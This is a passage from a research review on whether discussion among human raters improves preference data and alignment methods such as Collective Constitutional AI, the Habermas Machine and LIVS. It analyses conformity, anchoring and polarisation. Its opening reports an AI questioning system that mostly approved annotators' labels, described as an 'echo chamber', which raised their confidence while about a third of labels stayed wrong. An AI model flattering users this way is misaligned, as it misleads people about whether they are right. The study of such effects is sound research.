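The share of labels that participants felt "very sure" about rose from 57.5 to 85.3 percent across the two tasks, but it hardly changed in the 2018 study. The increased confidence is a mixed result because about a third of the relation labels with a known answer were still wrong. The system's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and one participant compared the experience to "an echo chamber". Being told that their reasoning makes sense could raise participants' confidence whether or not they are right.

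This kind of dialogue can also help people examine their own reasons, but it can't show them that another annotator understands "sarcastic" differently, which is part of what deliberation is for. Although the annotators never meet, they all talk to the same system. If its questions are biased, many people's labels could shift in the same direction and would no longer be independent. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes about the task, but its questions could still be biased.

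### Why agreement after discussion isn't reliability

Researchers often call labels reliable when annotators agree, meaning that other people following the same instructions would probably give the same labels. That inference depends on the annotators having worked independently. Suppose three people each toss a coin to label an item, then all adopt the majority's label. They now agree perfectly, but a second group doing the same thing would match them only half the time, because the agreement comes from how the group chose its label and not from anything about the item.

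*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar for chatbot replies. Six pairs of researchers started from the same brief definitions and scored replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and how humanlike they were. After scoring 50 replies separately, the members of each pair discussed their differences for half an hour. Two of the pairs then scored the same replies again, and repeated the process until their agreement reached 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because these two pairs had a target to reach, they were closer to negotiating a standard than to deliberating with no duty to agree.

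Both of these pairs reached the target, but agreement between members of different pairs stayed lower on all three qualities. Each pair had developed its own rules. One judged information content by how specific a reply was, while the other considered its length and whether it was factually correct. Two of the four remaining pairs ignored the user's message when judging whether a reply seemed humanlike, and the other two took it into account. The pairs differed least on appropriateness, which they all judged by whether the reply made sense in context.

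Each pair also wrote guidelines, which hired workers used to score 400 replies. The table shows how well the workers agreed with each other on the same scale.

| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used pair 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used pair 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used pair 1's, the other pair 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
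| Both used the same guidelines (pairs 3 to 6, average) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Each used different guidelines (pairs 3 to 6, average) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Only pairs 1 and 2 reached 0.7. The other four moved to new replies after each discussion instead of repeating the old ones. Yet workers agreed no better overall with the guidelines from pairs 1 and 2 than with those from the rest. With so few pairs this could be chance, but it suggests that much of what two people settle between themselves doesn't get written into the guidelines. The workers had even passed a screening test by agreeing closely with the researchers on a smaller set of replies.

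A simple way to test labels agreed through discussion is to see whether a new annotator chooses the same ones. In *Beyond the Keyword*, Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 Arabic posts containing the word for "anxiety" into six categories, such as personal worry, political concern and jokes. Two annotators working alone gave the same label 51.1 percent of the time. One of the researchers then proposed a label for every post, a second checked it, and they settled any differences by consensus. When another annotator labelled 200 of the posts from the written guidelines, only 60.5 percent of the labels matched the agreed ones. The match rate was 75.5 percent for labels that the researchers had recorded as verified consensus and 43.6 percent for those that had needed a ruling.

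The reviewers changed 23.5 percent of the labels on which the first two annotators had independently agreed, mostly because both had put posts in a catch-all category when the guidelines called for a different one. Agreement between annotators who work alone is evidence that a label is repeatable, but they may share a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues trained 12 annotators to classify messages from the chess players' chats. The annotators labelled 34 messages, looked at the researchers' reference labels and revised their own. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4 to 92.3 percent, but the researchers warn that the final scores "must not be interpreted as independent inter-annotator reliability". The scores measure how people respond after seeing the reference. The same reasoning applies when annotators revise after hearing each other's answers.

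The gap was large for one of their classifications, whether a message would be useful for an AI facilitator to say. Agreement beyond chance rose from 0.36 to 0.84 after the annotators saw the reference, but it was 0.61 when the researchers later had 12 of the chats labelled again independently. The messages were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but only the 0.61 indicates how well a new annotator would reproduce the labels.

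### What would count as improvement on a value question?

No test can show that a judgement of taste or value is correct, but a developer can test whether it depends on the particular discussion that produced it. The most direct way is to give the same items to several newly recruited groups that follow the same protocol. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein did something like this with online juries in 2021, when they reran cases to see whether the decisions would be the same.

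A fair test compares groups that discuss with majority votes among raters who work alone, because pooling judgements makes them more repeatable even without discussion. If each rater has an 80 percent chance of picking the more popular answer, two raters working alone will match 68 percent of the time. The majority of three such raters picks that answer 89.6 percent of the time, so two separate panels of three will match 81 percent of the time. In this example, groups of three that discuss would have to match more than 81 percent of the time to show that discussion helped.

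Matching verdicts may also be the wrong goal when people hold different values. If 60 percent of the population would prefer answer A after careful discussion, a good protocol should result in roughly 60 percent of each group preferring A, not unanimity.

Some of the data for such a test already exist. Schaekermann and colleagues ran up to 16 separate groups on each of the ten most ambiguous items in each task, and published all the labels and chats. Someone could calculate how often the groups settled on the same label for a review that might be sarcastic. They would have to allow for the bonus and for each group's initial disagreement.

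Judgements made after discussion should also stay the same when people repeat them alone a week or two later, and should do so more often than the judgements of people who never discussed the items. Confidence ratings collected at the end of the session can't replace this test, because people may feel sure only because someone has just agreed with them. The repeated items should look somewhat different, for example with a reworded prompt, or people may just remember what the group decided.

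Discussion would be most valuable for preference data if it improved labels on items that nobody discussed, since a developer can afford to have people discuss only a small share of items. There is little evidence on this, but it is not discouraging. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the two pairs that reached the target agreed less when they moved on to new replies, but they needed far fewer repeats to reach the target again. Some of what they had worked out on the earlier replies seems to have carried over.

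A developer could test this by having several groups discuss the same set of answers, then having every member judge new answers alone. Other raters would spend the same amount of time practising by themselves. If members of different groups agreed with each other more than the solo raters did, discussion would have helped separate groups arrive at a common standard. If agreement rose only within each group, as it largely did in Lee and colleagues' study, each group would have invented its own standard.

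## Has deliberation been used to train or guide language models?

Several projects have asked groups of people to help shape AI models, but few involved full deliberation, and some did not train a model on the results. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reward model learns better from raters who talk to each other than from raters who work alone.

The standard method already includes some conversation between researchers and raters, though not among raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how it trained InstructGPT, in which the researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI also counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. These practices probably make labels more consistent by teaching everyone the researchers' standard,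 whereas deliberation would also let raters question that standard.

### Ratings of group statements

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and divided them into 746 groups of four or five. For each question, such as whether to lower speed limits, everyone in a group wrote a short opinion, and a language model used the opinions to draft several statements of common ground. Each person then rated every draft from 1 to 7 for quality and for how much they agreed with it.

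The researchers turned the agreement ratings into preference data. Six rated drafts make 15 pairs, and any pair with unequal ratings shows which draft the person preferred. A reward model learned to predict these preferences from what the person had written. It gives each draft a separate score for each member of the group, whereas an ordinary reward model gives an answer one score for everybody. A formula then combines each draft's scores, and the system chooses the draft with the highest combined score.

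Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the formulas in either the average or the lowest agreement, although the formulas can favor different drafts. Suppose the predicted scores for four people are 6, 6, 6 and 2 for one draft, and 5, 5, 4 and 4 for another. The first has the higher average (5 against 4.5), but the second is better for the least satisfied person (4 against 2). Perhaps the drafts in the study rarely differed this sharply.

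Participants preferred the trained model's statements more than 70 percent of the time over those of models that had only received instructions, and more than 65 percent of the time over the best opinions written by people. When the researchers secretly left someone's opinion out, that person was more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, so the statements reflected what people had written.

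But the participants never talked to each other and encountered other people's views only through the model's drafts. We also can't tell from the project whether the process made anyone's judgements more coherent. Everyone rated each draft twice, but the researchers used the repeated ratings to remove unreliable raters' data before training. Any cycles in a person's preferences also can't be seen in ratings.

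*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which came closer to deliberation. Participants wrote critiques of the first group statement, and the model used them to write a revised version. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view.

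Participants could share their reasons with one another through the critiques, but only after the model had selected and reworded them. If the model tends to soften a certain kind of objection, it will do so in every group. The AI system that questioned annotators about sarcasm posed the same risk.

Both projects also trained a model for an unusual job, writing group statements. Such a statement can succeed by staying vague where the members disagree, but someone who asks a chatbot about speed limits may want to know exactly what people disagree about. Ratings of group statements might therefore be poor training data for ordinary answers.

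### Principles from public votes

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaces some human comparisons with comparisons made by an AI model. The model picks between two answers according to a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and developers use these choices in training. The list of principles is called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to supply the principles.

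They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable ones. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement.)

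The researchers chose statements with support across opinion groups, rather than those most popular overall. They used voting patterns to sort participants into two groups, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other scores 0.475, while one with 86 percent support in both scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so even a statement with unanimous support in one group needed at least 72 percent support in the other.

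*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The formula partly addresses this objection, since the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. But it doesn't protect people whose view is unpopular in both groups.

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same.

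The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. They favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness by 22 points on the Elo scale, equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100, which was only just significant. (The results table labels this score "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

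This is a well-controlled test of whether a different constitution changes a model, but it doesn't test deliberation, because participants voted on statements and couldn't reply to them. The two constitutions also came from different people, so the effect of the voting process can't be separated from the effect of who took part. A test of deliberation would need a third constitution from a similar sample of the public who discussed the statements before voting.

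The votes look coherent by one measure, since the shares who agreed and disagreed with a typical statement were 75 percentage points apart. But participants approved each principle separately, and it is easier to agree that an AI should be both respectful and truthful than to decide which matters more when a user asks for an honest opinion of a bad poem. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

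Conflicts between principles could produce cycles in the training data, because Constitutional AI applies one principle at a time. People could decide which principle should take priority by discussing specific conflicts, but not by voting on each principle separately.

### Rules and policies from discussion

In Google DeepMind's *STELA* project (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), focus groups with members of four historically underrepresented communities in the United States discussed examples of language-model output. The researchers drew norms and rules for model behavior from these discussions, but didn't train a model on the rules. The project therefore suggests that discussing output can bring out criteria that developers might miss, but it didn't test whether using those criteria produces a better model.

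Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger project, the 2023 Community Forum on generative AI, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed in small online groups how chatbots should behave. As in other Deliberative Polls, participants rated policy proposals before and after the discussion. Stanford later organised a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. The ratings can inform a company's policies, but they aren't comparisons between answers, and there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has trained a model on them.

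Laboratories now also use long written documents to train models, such as the one Anthropic published in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), so deliberation can influence a model through its rules as well as through preference comparisons. *Our approach to the model spec* describes OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, as "a shared framework for training, evaluation, and governance". A few hours of discussion about one rule could affect a model's answers to many prompts, but someone still has to turn what people said into precise instructions. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public choose the goals and experts write rules to achieve them.

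OpenAI has asked the public about the Model Spec, but its two descriptions of this work suggest that participants judged alone, although neither explicitly rules out discussion. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 individuals gave their thoughts, "each reviewing model behavior" and proposed rules. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

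The survey reached many people, but those who disagreed with the Model Spec may have held different values or misunderstood what a rule was for. OpenAI could find out how often each happens by giving the same disputed cases to small groups and asking each member for a private judgement before and after the group talks.

### Streets rated alone and in groups

*Street review* (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025) is the most direct comparison of solo and group judgements in an AI project. In the study, 12 residents scored images of 20 Montréal streets from 1 to 4 for accessibility, practicality, aesthetics and inclusivity. They first worked alone, then met in three groups of three to five people, where they discussed their reasons and had to negotiate one shared score for each image.

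The solo and group scores differed. On Vivian Avenue, for example, solo scores for inclusivity averaged 2.07 but the group rating was 2.6 (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025, *Negotiative Alignment*). The researchers had divided the 12 residents into six demographic categories of two people each. The two LGBTQIA2+ residents gave the street an average of 3.0, and no other category averaged more than 2.0.

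The group rating was therefore more than an average of what people already thought. The LGBTQIA2+ residents may have pointed out something the others had missed, or the others may have deferred to them on this subject. Nobody gave another private score after the discussion, so we can't tell from the data which happened. We also can't tell from one street, chosen as an illustration, whether discussion usually moved scores this way.

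Discussion resolved some factual misunderstandings, such as whether a street had ramps, but disagreements that came from people's identities or cultural experiences persisted. This fits the idea that talking helps with careless mistakes and missing information more than with differences in values, although the evidence is the researchers' interpretation of three conversations.

*The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis (Mushkani, 2026), reports that group scores agreed with each other more than individual scores did on all four criteria, though agreement remained lower for inclusivity than for aesthetics. Pooling several people's judgments probably explains some of the increase by itself. If single raters had a reliability of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of four raters who never spoke would have a reliability of 0.63. It would be fairer to compare the group scores with the average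 of each group's solo scores.

Agreement may also depend on asking people for scores rather than rankings. In a separate exercise, 17 residents each ranked seven images from best to worst on 12 criteria. Their agreement on which streets were practical or inclusive was close to zero or negative. Two people can both give a street 2 out of 4 and still disagree about whether it is better than another street. Preference data depend on such comparisons, so groups that converge on scores might not converge on preferences.

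Mushkani and Koseki then trained a model to predict the scores from street images. It explained 89 percent of the variation in scores on held-out images, although all the training scores came from the same 12 people and 60 locations. The model produces 28 scores for each image, 24 for the six demographic categories and four described as "group-level". If the group-level scores came from the discussions, the model was trained on both solo and group judgements of the same items. But Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, calls them "aggregate" scores, so they may just be averages.

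Even if they did come from the discussions, the model's accuracy wouldn't show which judgements were better. A group that marked every street with wide pavements as inclusive could make its scores easy to predict while ignoring most of what inclusivity means.

### Discussing criteria, then comparing alone

A second Montréal project used discussion to choose the criteria, then collected the preference data. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations for two years. Across six workshops, 28 residents looked at pictures of public spaces and described what made the spaces welcoming or unwelcoming. They produced 634 concepts, which later participants helped reduce to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

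Eighteen people then compared pairs of AI-generated images of public spaces. For each pair, they used sliders to show which image was better on three of the six criteria, or marked the two as equal. The researchers used 35,510 of these comparisons to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

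This order of work is practical because a small number of discussions shaped the criteria for tens of thousands of comparisons, which annotators could then make on their own. But no second set of annotators worked from criteria the researchers had written themselves, so the project can't show whether the workshops improved the data.

Training also discarded some of the detail the workshops produced. The method needs one winner for each pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across the three criteria. An image that was better for comfort and invitingness but worse for accessibility counted as the winner, even if a wheelchair user couldn't enter the space it showed.

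This kind of vote can create a cycle from the judgements of one consistent person. If someone ranks three images x, y, z for accessibility, y, z, x for comfort and z, x, y for safety, the three criteria conflict in the same way as the three raters in Condorcet's example. Discussion could clarify each criterion without preventing the cycle, because the cycle comes from how the researchers combine the criteria.

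Residents at a 25-person workshop compared the adjusted model's images with the original model's. Mushkani reports the results of 2,100 comparisons.

| Judgement | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the adjusted model | 700 | 33.3% |
| Preferred the original model | 300 | 14.3% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

When people had a preference, they chose the adjusted model 70 percent of the time, so training moved the images in a direction residents liked. But in more than half of comparisons, they favoured neither image. Neutral answers were more common when the images looked alike, when the prompt was vague, or when the criterion depended on something an image can't show. Mushkani argues that neutral answers should count as evidence that some comparisons have no clear answer, but acknowledges that people may also choose "neutral" because they are tired.

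The high neutral share doesn't show that the workshops failed, because training used only comparisons with a clear preference, and the adjusted model may often have produced images much like the original's. But a developer who reported only the 70 percent figure would leave out how often raters were neutral. The published margin of error for the neutral share, about two percentage points either way, is probably too small, because it treats the 2,100 comparisons as independent even though at most 25 people made them.

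### The missing head-to-head test

A direct test would compare a reward model trained on labels from raters who had discussed the answers with one trained on independent labels for the same answers. No such study seems to exist. The closest projects each lack something this test needs.

| Project | What people discussed | Final record | What the record trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group statements (2022) | Nothing directly; a model combined their opinions | Private ratings | A reward model and a model that drafts statements |
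| Habermas Machine | A draft statement, through written critiques | Private judgements of statements | A model that drafts statements |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Nothing directly; people voted on statements | Written principles | A chatbot |
| STELA | Examples of model output | Rules | Nothing |
| Community Forums | Policy proposals for AI | Ratings before and after | Nothing, as far as is known |
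| Street Review | Street images | Solo scores and shared scores | A model that scores street images |
| LIVS | Criteria for public spaces | Comparisons made alone | An image generator |

Only the Community Forums and Street Review recorded people's judgements of the same items before and after discussion. Forum participants judged policies, and 12 people scored images in Street Review. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) built reward models from reflective dialogues, but each dialogue involved only one person, and the paper leaves group values to future research.

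Part of the difficulty is scale. The training data for the group statements came from 1,524 people, and a reward model for a general chatbot has to cover far more subjects. A dozen people can't supply enough comparisons for that. A test could instead cover a narrow area, such as medical questions, where a smaller set of labels might be enough to train and compare two reward models.

The test would also have to account for the number of labels. Suppose independent raters choose the more popular of two answers 80 percent of the time, and discussion raises this to 85 percent. The gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores would grow from 1.39 to 1.73, but their order would stay the same. About 1.7 times as many independent labels would identify that order as reliably as the labels collected after discussion. If discussion multiplies the cost per label by more than that, the developer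 would do better to hire more raters. This calculation favors discussion, because it assumes that raters who have talked to each other still make independent errors.

The case for discussion is stronger when it changes which answer wins, as it did in eight of the 13 Deliberative Poll cases. Collecting more independent labels would only make the original winner more certain. But when discussion changes the winner, someone has to decide which winner is right. Comparing a reward model trained on discussed labels with one trained on independent labels doesn't by itself settle this, because each model has an advantage when the test labels were collected the same way as its training labels.

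Researchers could reduce this problem by testing both models on both kinds of label, using new raters and new answers. They could also include questions with checkable answers and cases where an answer flatters a user who is wrong. If the model trained on discussed labels did better on these and also predicted new groups' judgements more accurately, it would have learned something from discussion beyond the habits of one set of raters.

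## When does discussion produce agreement for the wrong reasons?

Raters can agree after a discussion because someone gave them a good reason. They can also agree because they copied the majority, followed the first speaker, deferred to a confident colleague, or heard one side argued better than the other. The final labels look the same in every case. Experiments on factual questions have found these pressures, but they also show that short discussions in separate groups can make pooled answers much more accurate. A developer who wants that accuracy without the pressures needs ways to tell why raters agreed.

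### Copying other people's answers

Conformity means changing a stated judgement to match others without hearing a reason. According to *A normative theory of luck*, people may conform because they think others know more or because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. The first motive can be sensible for the person who copies, but either way their vote adds little to the votes they copied.

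In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied copying without discussion. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. The students sat in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds they saw the session's average estimate for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the rest. The researchers paid for accurate estimates, so nobody earned anything by agreeing.

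Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread of students' answers but did not significantly reduce the group's error. Students also became more confident as their estimates converged. When they did not see other people's estimates, the spread and the error hardly changed.

People can converge without their average guess becoming more accurate. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the true answer is 8 and two people guess 6 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 36, which average 20, and the variance of their guesses is 16. Their average guess is 10, with a squared error of 20 − 16 = 4. If they see each other's guesses and move to 9 and 11, their average squared error falls to 5 and the variance falls to 1, so the group's squared error is still 4. Both people are now closer to the truth,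 but anyone looking at their guesses would wrongly conclude that the answer lies between 9 and 11.

Paying people for their own accuracy doesn't necessarily stop them from copying each other. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* links such incentives to worse group decisions. The average is often closer to the truth than a single guess, so someone paid for being right has good reason to move towards it, but the group then loses an independent estimate.

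To measure conformity among raters, a developer could show raters on some panels only how the other members voted, and let raters on other panels exchange reasons. If raters change their answers as much after seeing only the votes as they do after a full discussion, the reasons probably contributed little.

### Four small groups against 1,400 individuals

Letting people talk can reverse the Zurich result. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked a live audience of 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer, and afterward everyone answered all eight alone again.

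The average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of the first answers from all 1,400 people in the groups with complete data. Having a second try doesn't explain this, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3 percent.

Members of the same group moved closer together, much as the Zurich students had. But the group answers were less biased than the average of the members' first guesses, and different groups moved further apart. Pooling final answers from people who had each been in a different group therefore gave 26 percent less error than pooling the same number of answers from whole groups.

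For preference data, the final private answers matter most. When Navajas and colleagues pooled these answers, the results were more accurate overall than the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. So raters may benefit from discussion without settling on a shared label. The experiment can't show how people would do if they didn't have to agree, because every group had to reach an answer before its members gave their final private ones.

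Talking isn't the only difference between the two experiments. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends jointly on how concentrated it is in a few people and how the initial estimates are distributed. A panel whose early judgements lean the wrong way may therefore need a different structure from one whose errors mostly cancel out.

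### Following the first speaker

Anchoring occurs when opinions expressed early affect the outcome more than later ones. In the computer model by Rafiee Rad and colleagues, where listeners move towards each ranking they hear, anchoring appears even though participants make no reasoning mistakes. This happens because only the first speaker announces an original opinion. The second speaker has already moved towards the first, and the third has moved twice.

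Speaking order can also change the scores raters end up with. Suppose three raters score an answer 9, 3 and 3 out of 10, and each listener moves halfway towards every score they hear. If the rater with the 9 speaks first, the other two move to 6 before either has spoken. After all three have spoken, the scores are 6.75, 6 and 6, with an average of 6.25. If the rater with the 9 speaks last, the final average is 4.

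Rafiee Rad and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 99 people and gave each person a random weight, which set how far listeners moved towards that person's ranking. They measured the distance between each person's original ranking and the group's final one, as a share of the largest possible distance. Speaking first reduced this distance by 21.7 percentage points on average, while having the highest weight reduced it by only 2.4. In groups of 51, the final ranking was 10.5 points closer to the second speaker's original ranking than to the last speaker's, and 4.8 points closer to the third's. From the fifth speaker on, the order made no difference.

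Panels of raters are usually small, and in simulated groups of three, having the highest weight mattered more than speaking first. The person with the highest weight came closest to the final ranking, or tied for closest, in 63.6 percent of runs, compared with 54 percent for the first speaker. In groups of seven, speaking first mattered more. The advantage of speaking first also fell to 4.7 points when listeners gave their own views at least half the weight. The model therefore can't predict how large the effect would be among real raters.

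Anchoring also complicates the evidence on single-peaked preferences. The version of S that allows for ties was about 0.23 higher in runs where the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the result as anyone else's. A rise in S after a discussion may therefore partly reflect who spoke first.

Anchoring is one of the easier effects to detect. If the developer randomizes the speaking order and final judgements resemble the first speaker's original judgement more than other speakers', the extra resemblance must come from speaking first. Rafiee Rad and colleagues suspect that dividing people into small groups and reshuffling them would weaken the effect, but they haven't tested this.

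A written draft can also anchor a discussion. In *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, Tu and Goel (2026) analyse a process in which randomly chosen pairs take turns revising a shared proposal. In their example, a professor drafts a rule for a research lab and students revise it two at a time, making smaller changes than they would like because the draft already looks official. Raters who revise a developer's labelling criteria would be in a similar position.

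The model places the proposal and each person's ideal on a line from 0 to 1. Without anchoring, each pair moves the proposal to the median of their two ideals and the current proposal. With anchoring of strength λ, it moves only part of the way:

new proposal = (1 − λ) × median + λ × current proposal

If the current proposal is 0.2 and the pair's ideals are 0.5 and 0.9, the median of the three is 0.5. With λ = 0.6, the proposal moves to 0.32.

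Strong anchoring makes the first draft matter for longer. Suppose half the population wants 0, the other half wants 1, and the same sequence of pairs revises two different first drafts. After ten rounds, the gap between the two versions would average 0.1 percent of its original size without anchoring and 11 percent with λ = 0.6.

Anchoring has an advantage in the long run because it makes the proposal depend less on which pair revised it last. Tu and Goel prove that the proposal's average distance from people's ideals ends up no greater than it would be without anchoring, and often smaller. But a labelling project might have only two or three rounds of revision, too few to get this benefit. The result is also purely theoretical and covers a single dimension. A project could check for anchoring by giving panels different first drafts and seeing whether their final criteria still differ.

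### Deferring to confident members

People may also follow whoever sounds most certain. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 59 people factual questions, showed them another person's answers and confidence, and recorded how they revised their own answers. In a model based on these revisions, repeated contact can make a group either converge or split.

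In a second experiment, Navajas and colleagues asked 100 people in groups of five to rate from 0 to 10 how much various ways of deciding had contributed to their group's answers. Sharing arguments and reasoning together averaged 7.7, while following the people who expressed the most confidence averaged between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question. People may overstate how much they reasoned, but the main experiment also suggests that groups did more than defer to confident members. Their answers were more accurate than a simulated average that gave those members more weight.

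They were also more accurate than a rule based on how far each person resisted influence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in resistance to improve group estimates, since people who resist may know something the others don't. On a question of taste, though, they may just be stubborn.

Confidence is only a problem when it doesn't match knowledge. To test whether it sways a panel, a developer can include some questions with known answers and have raters privately record their judgement and confidence before they talk. The developer can then compare how often the others follow a confident member who is right with how often they follow one who is wrong. Similar rates would suggest that the panel is responding to the confidence itself. Status needs a separate test, in which the developer tells some panels judging medical answers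 which member is a doctor and doesn't tell others. The difference between the panels would show how much the title matters.

### Mock juries and polarisation

A group polarises when discussion moves it further in the direction it already leaned. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, found this among mock juries deciding how severely to punish a defendant. Deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones when jurors used a rating scale, but shifted awards upwards when they set punitive damages in dollars. Individual jurors' dollar awards were already erratic, and deliberation made awards more erratic.

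Sunstein and colleagues attribute the upward shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Something similar could happen when raters discuss chatbot answers, though nobody seems to have tested this. "This could get someone hurt" may be harder to argue against than "this is more useful". If so, panels that discuss safety would drift towards caution whatever the merits of the answers.

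Polarisation usually wouldn't change which answer wins, but it would widen the margin. If 70 percent of raters prefer answer A before a discussion and 90 percent do afterwards, the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores grows from 0.85 to 2.20. A language model trained on the scores from after the discussion would learn to favour A much more strongly, even if the raters had heard nothing new.

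When panels converge on their initial majority, the result also depends more on who happens to be on each panel. Suppose 60 percent of a population prefers A and the rest prefer B. About 32 percent of randomly chosen panels of five would start with a majority for B. If every panel became unanimous behind its majority, 68 percent of the final judgements would favour A, and each panel would provide only one independent opinion.

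### What happened in Deliberative Polls

These effects were weak in Deliberative Polls. Luskin and colleagues examined 21 polls in which 372 small groups discussed 139 policy issues, giving 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three changes for each combination. *Homogenisation* is the fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions. *Polarisation* is the movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. *Domination* is the movement of that average towards the initial opinions of the group's socially advantaged members. Negative values indicate the opposite effect.

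| Change | Average | Share of cases where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

The average homogenisation is tiny. In a group of 20 with a typical spread of opinion, just two people moving 0.1 closer to the average would produce slightly more. Individual opinions moved by 0.203 on average, so the small effect wasn't due to participants refusing to change their minds. The results for individual groups also clustered closely around zero, which suggests that the average isn't small because strong effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

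The domination figures are less reassuring for raters because they compare broad social categories, and so would not detect domination by a talkative or confident person outside the advantaged groups. The analysis also has no control group, so some of the slight movement towards the middle may be regression to the mean, in which unusually extreme measurements tend to be less extreme the next time.

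Luskin and colleagues credit the polls' random sampling, random assignment to small groups, and two rules. Organisers don't ask participants to reach a decision, and they discourage shows of hands and public statements of policy preferences. The explanation is plausible, since the mock juries did have to return a verdict. But the researchers acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on the effects of individual features, and their own data can't separate those effects.

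A developer could calculate the same three measures for raters who score answers before and after discussion. The developer would need data from many panels to interpret the results, because a single panel may converge or become more extreme for good reasons. A consistent tendency across many panels and topics would be more worrying.

### Persuasion by a skilled arguer

A good arguer may win people over to either side. As in the MicroTalk experiments, better writing can make people more willing to change their answers without making the changes more likely to be right. Giving raters equal speaking time can't solve this, because one rater may make a much more persuasive case than another in the same two minutes.

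Some evidence favours discussion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had judges choose between two competing statements, and its title gives the main result. In a formal debate, both statements have an advocate, but on a panel of raters, four people may like the same answer and the fifth may be poor at explaining what is wrong with it.

To separate persuasive skill from the merits of an answer, researchers could have the same persuasive rater argue for answer A in some panels and answer B in others, or do the same with a pair of equally polished written arguments. If panels move towards whichever answer has the better advocate, their agreement is weak evidence about which answer is better. On questions with known answers, it also helps to count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, since a small net gain can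 hide many cases where raters were persuaded to adopt the wrong answer.

### How many independent raters is a panel worth?

Every one of these mechanisms can cause raters to make the same mistakes, which reduces the information in their votes. Suppose each of n raters makes an error with variance v, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then

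v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m raters with independent errors, it would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

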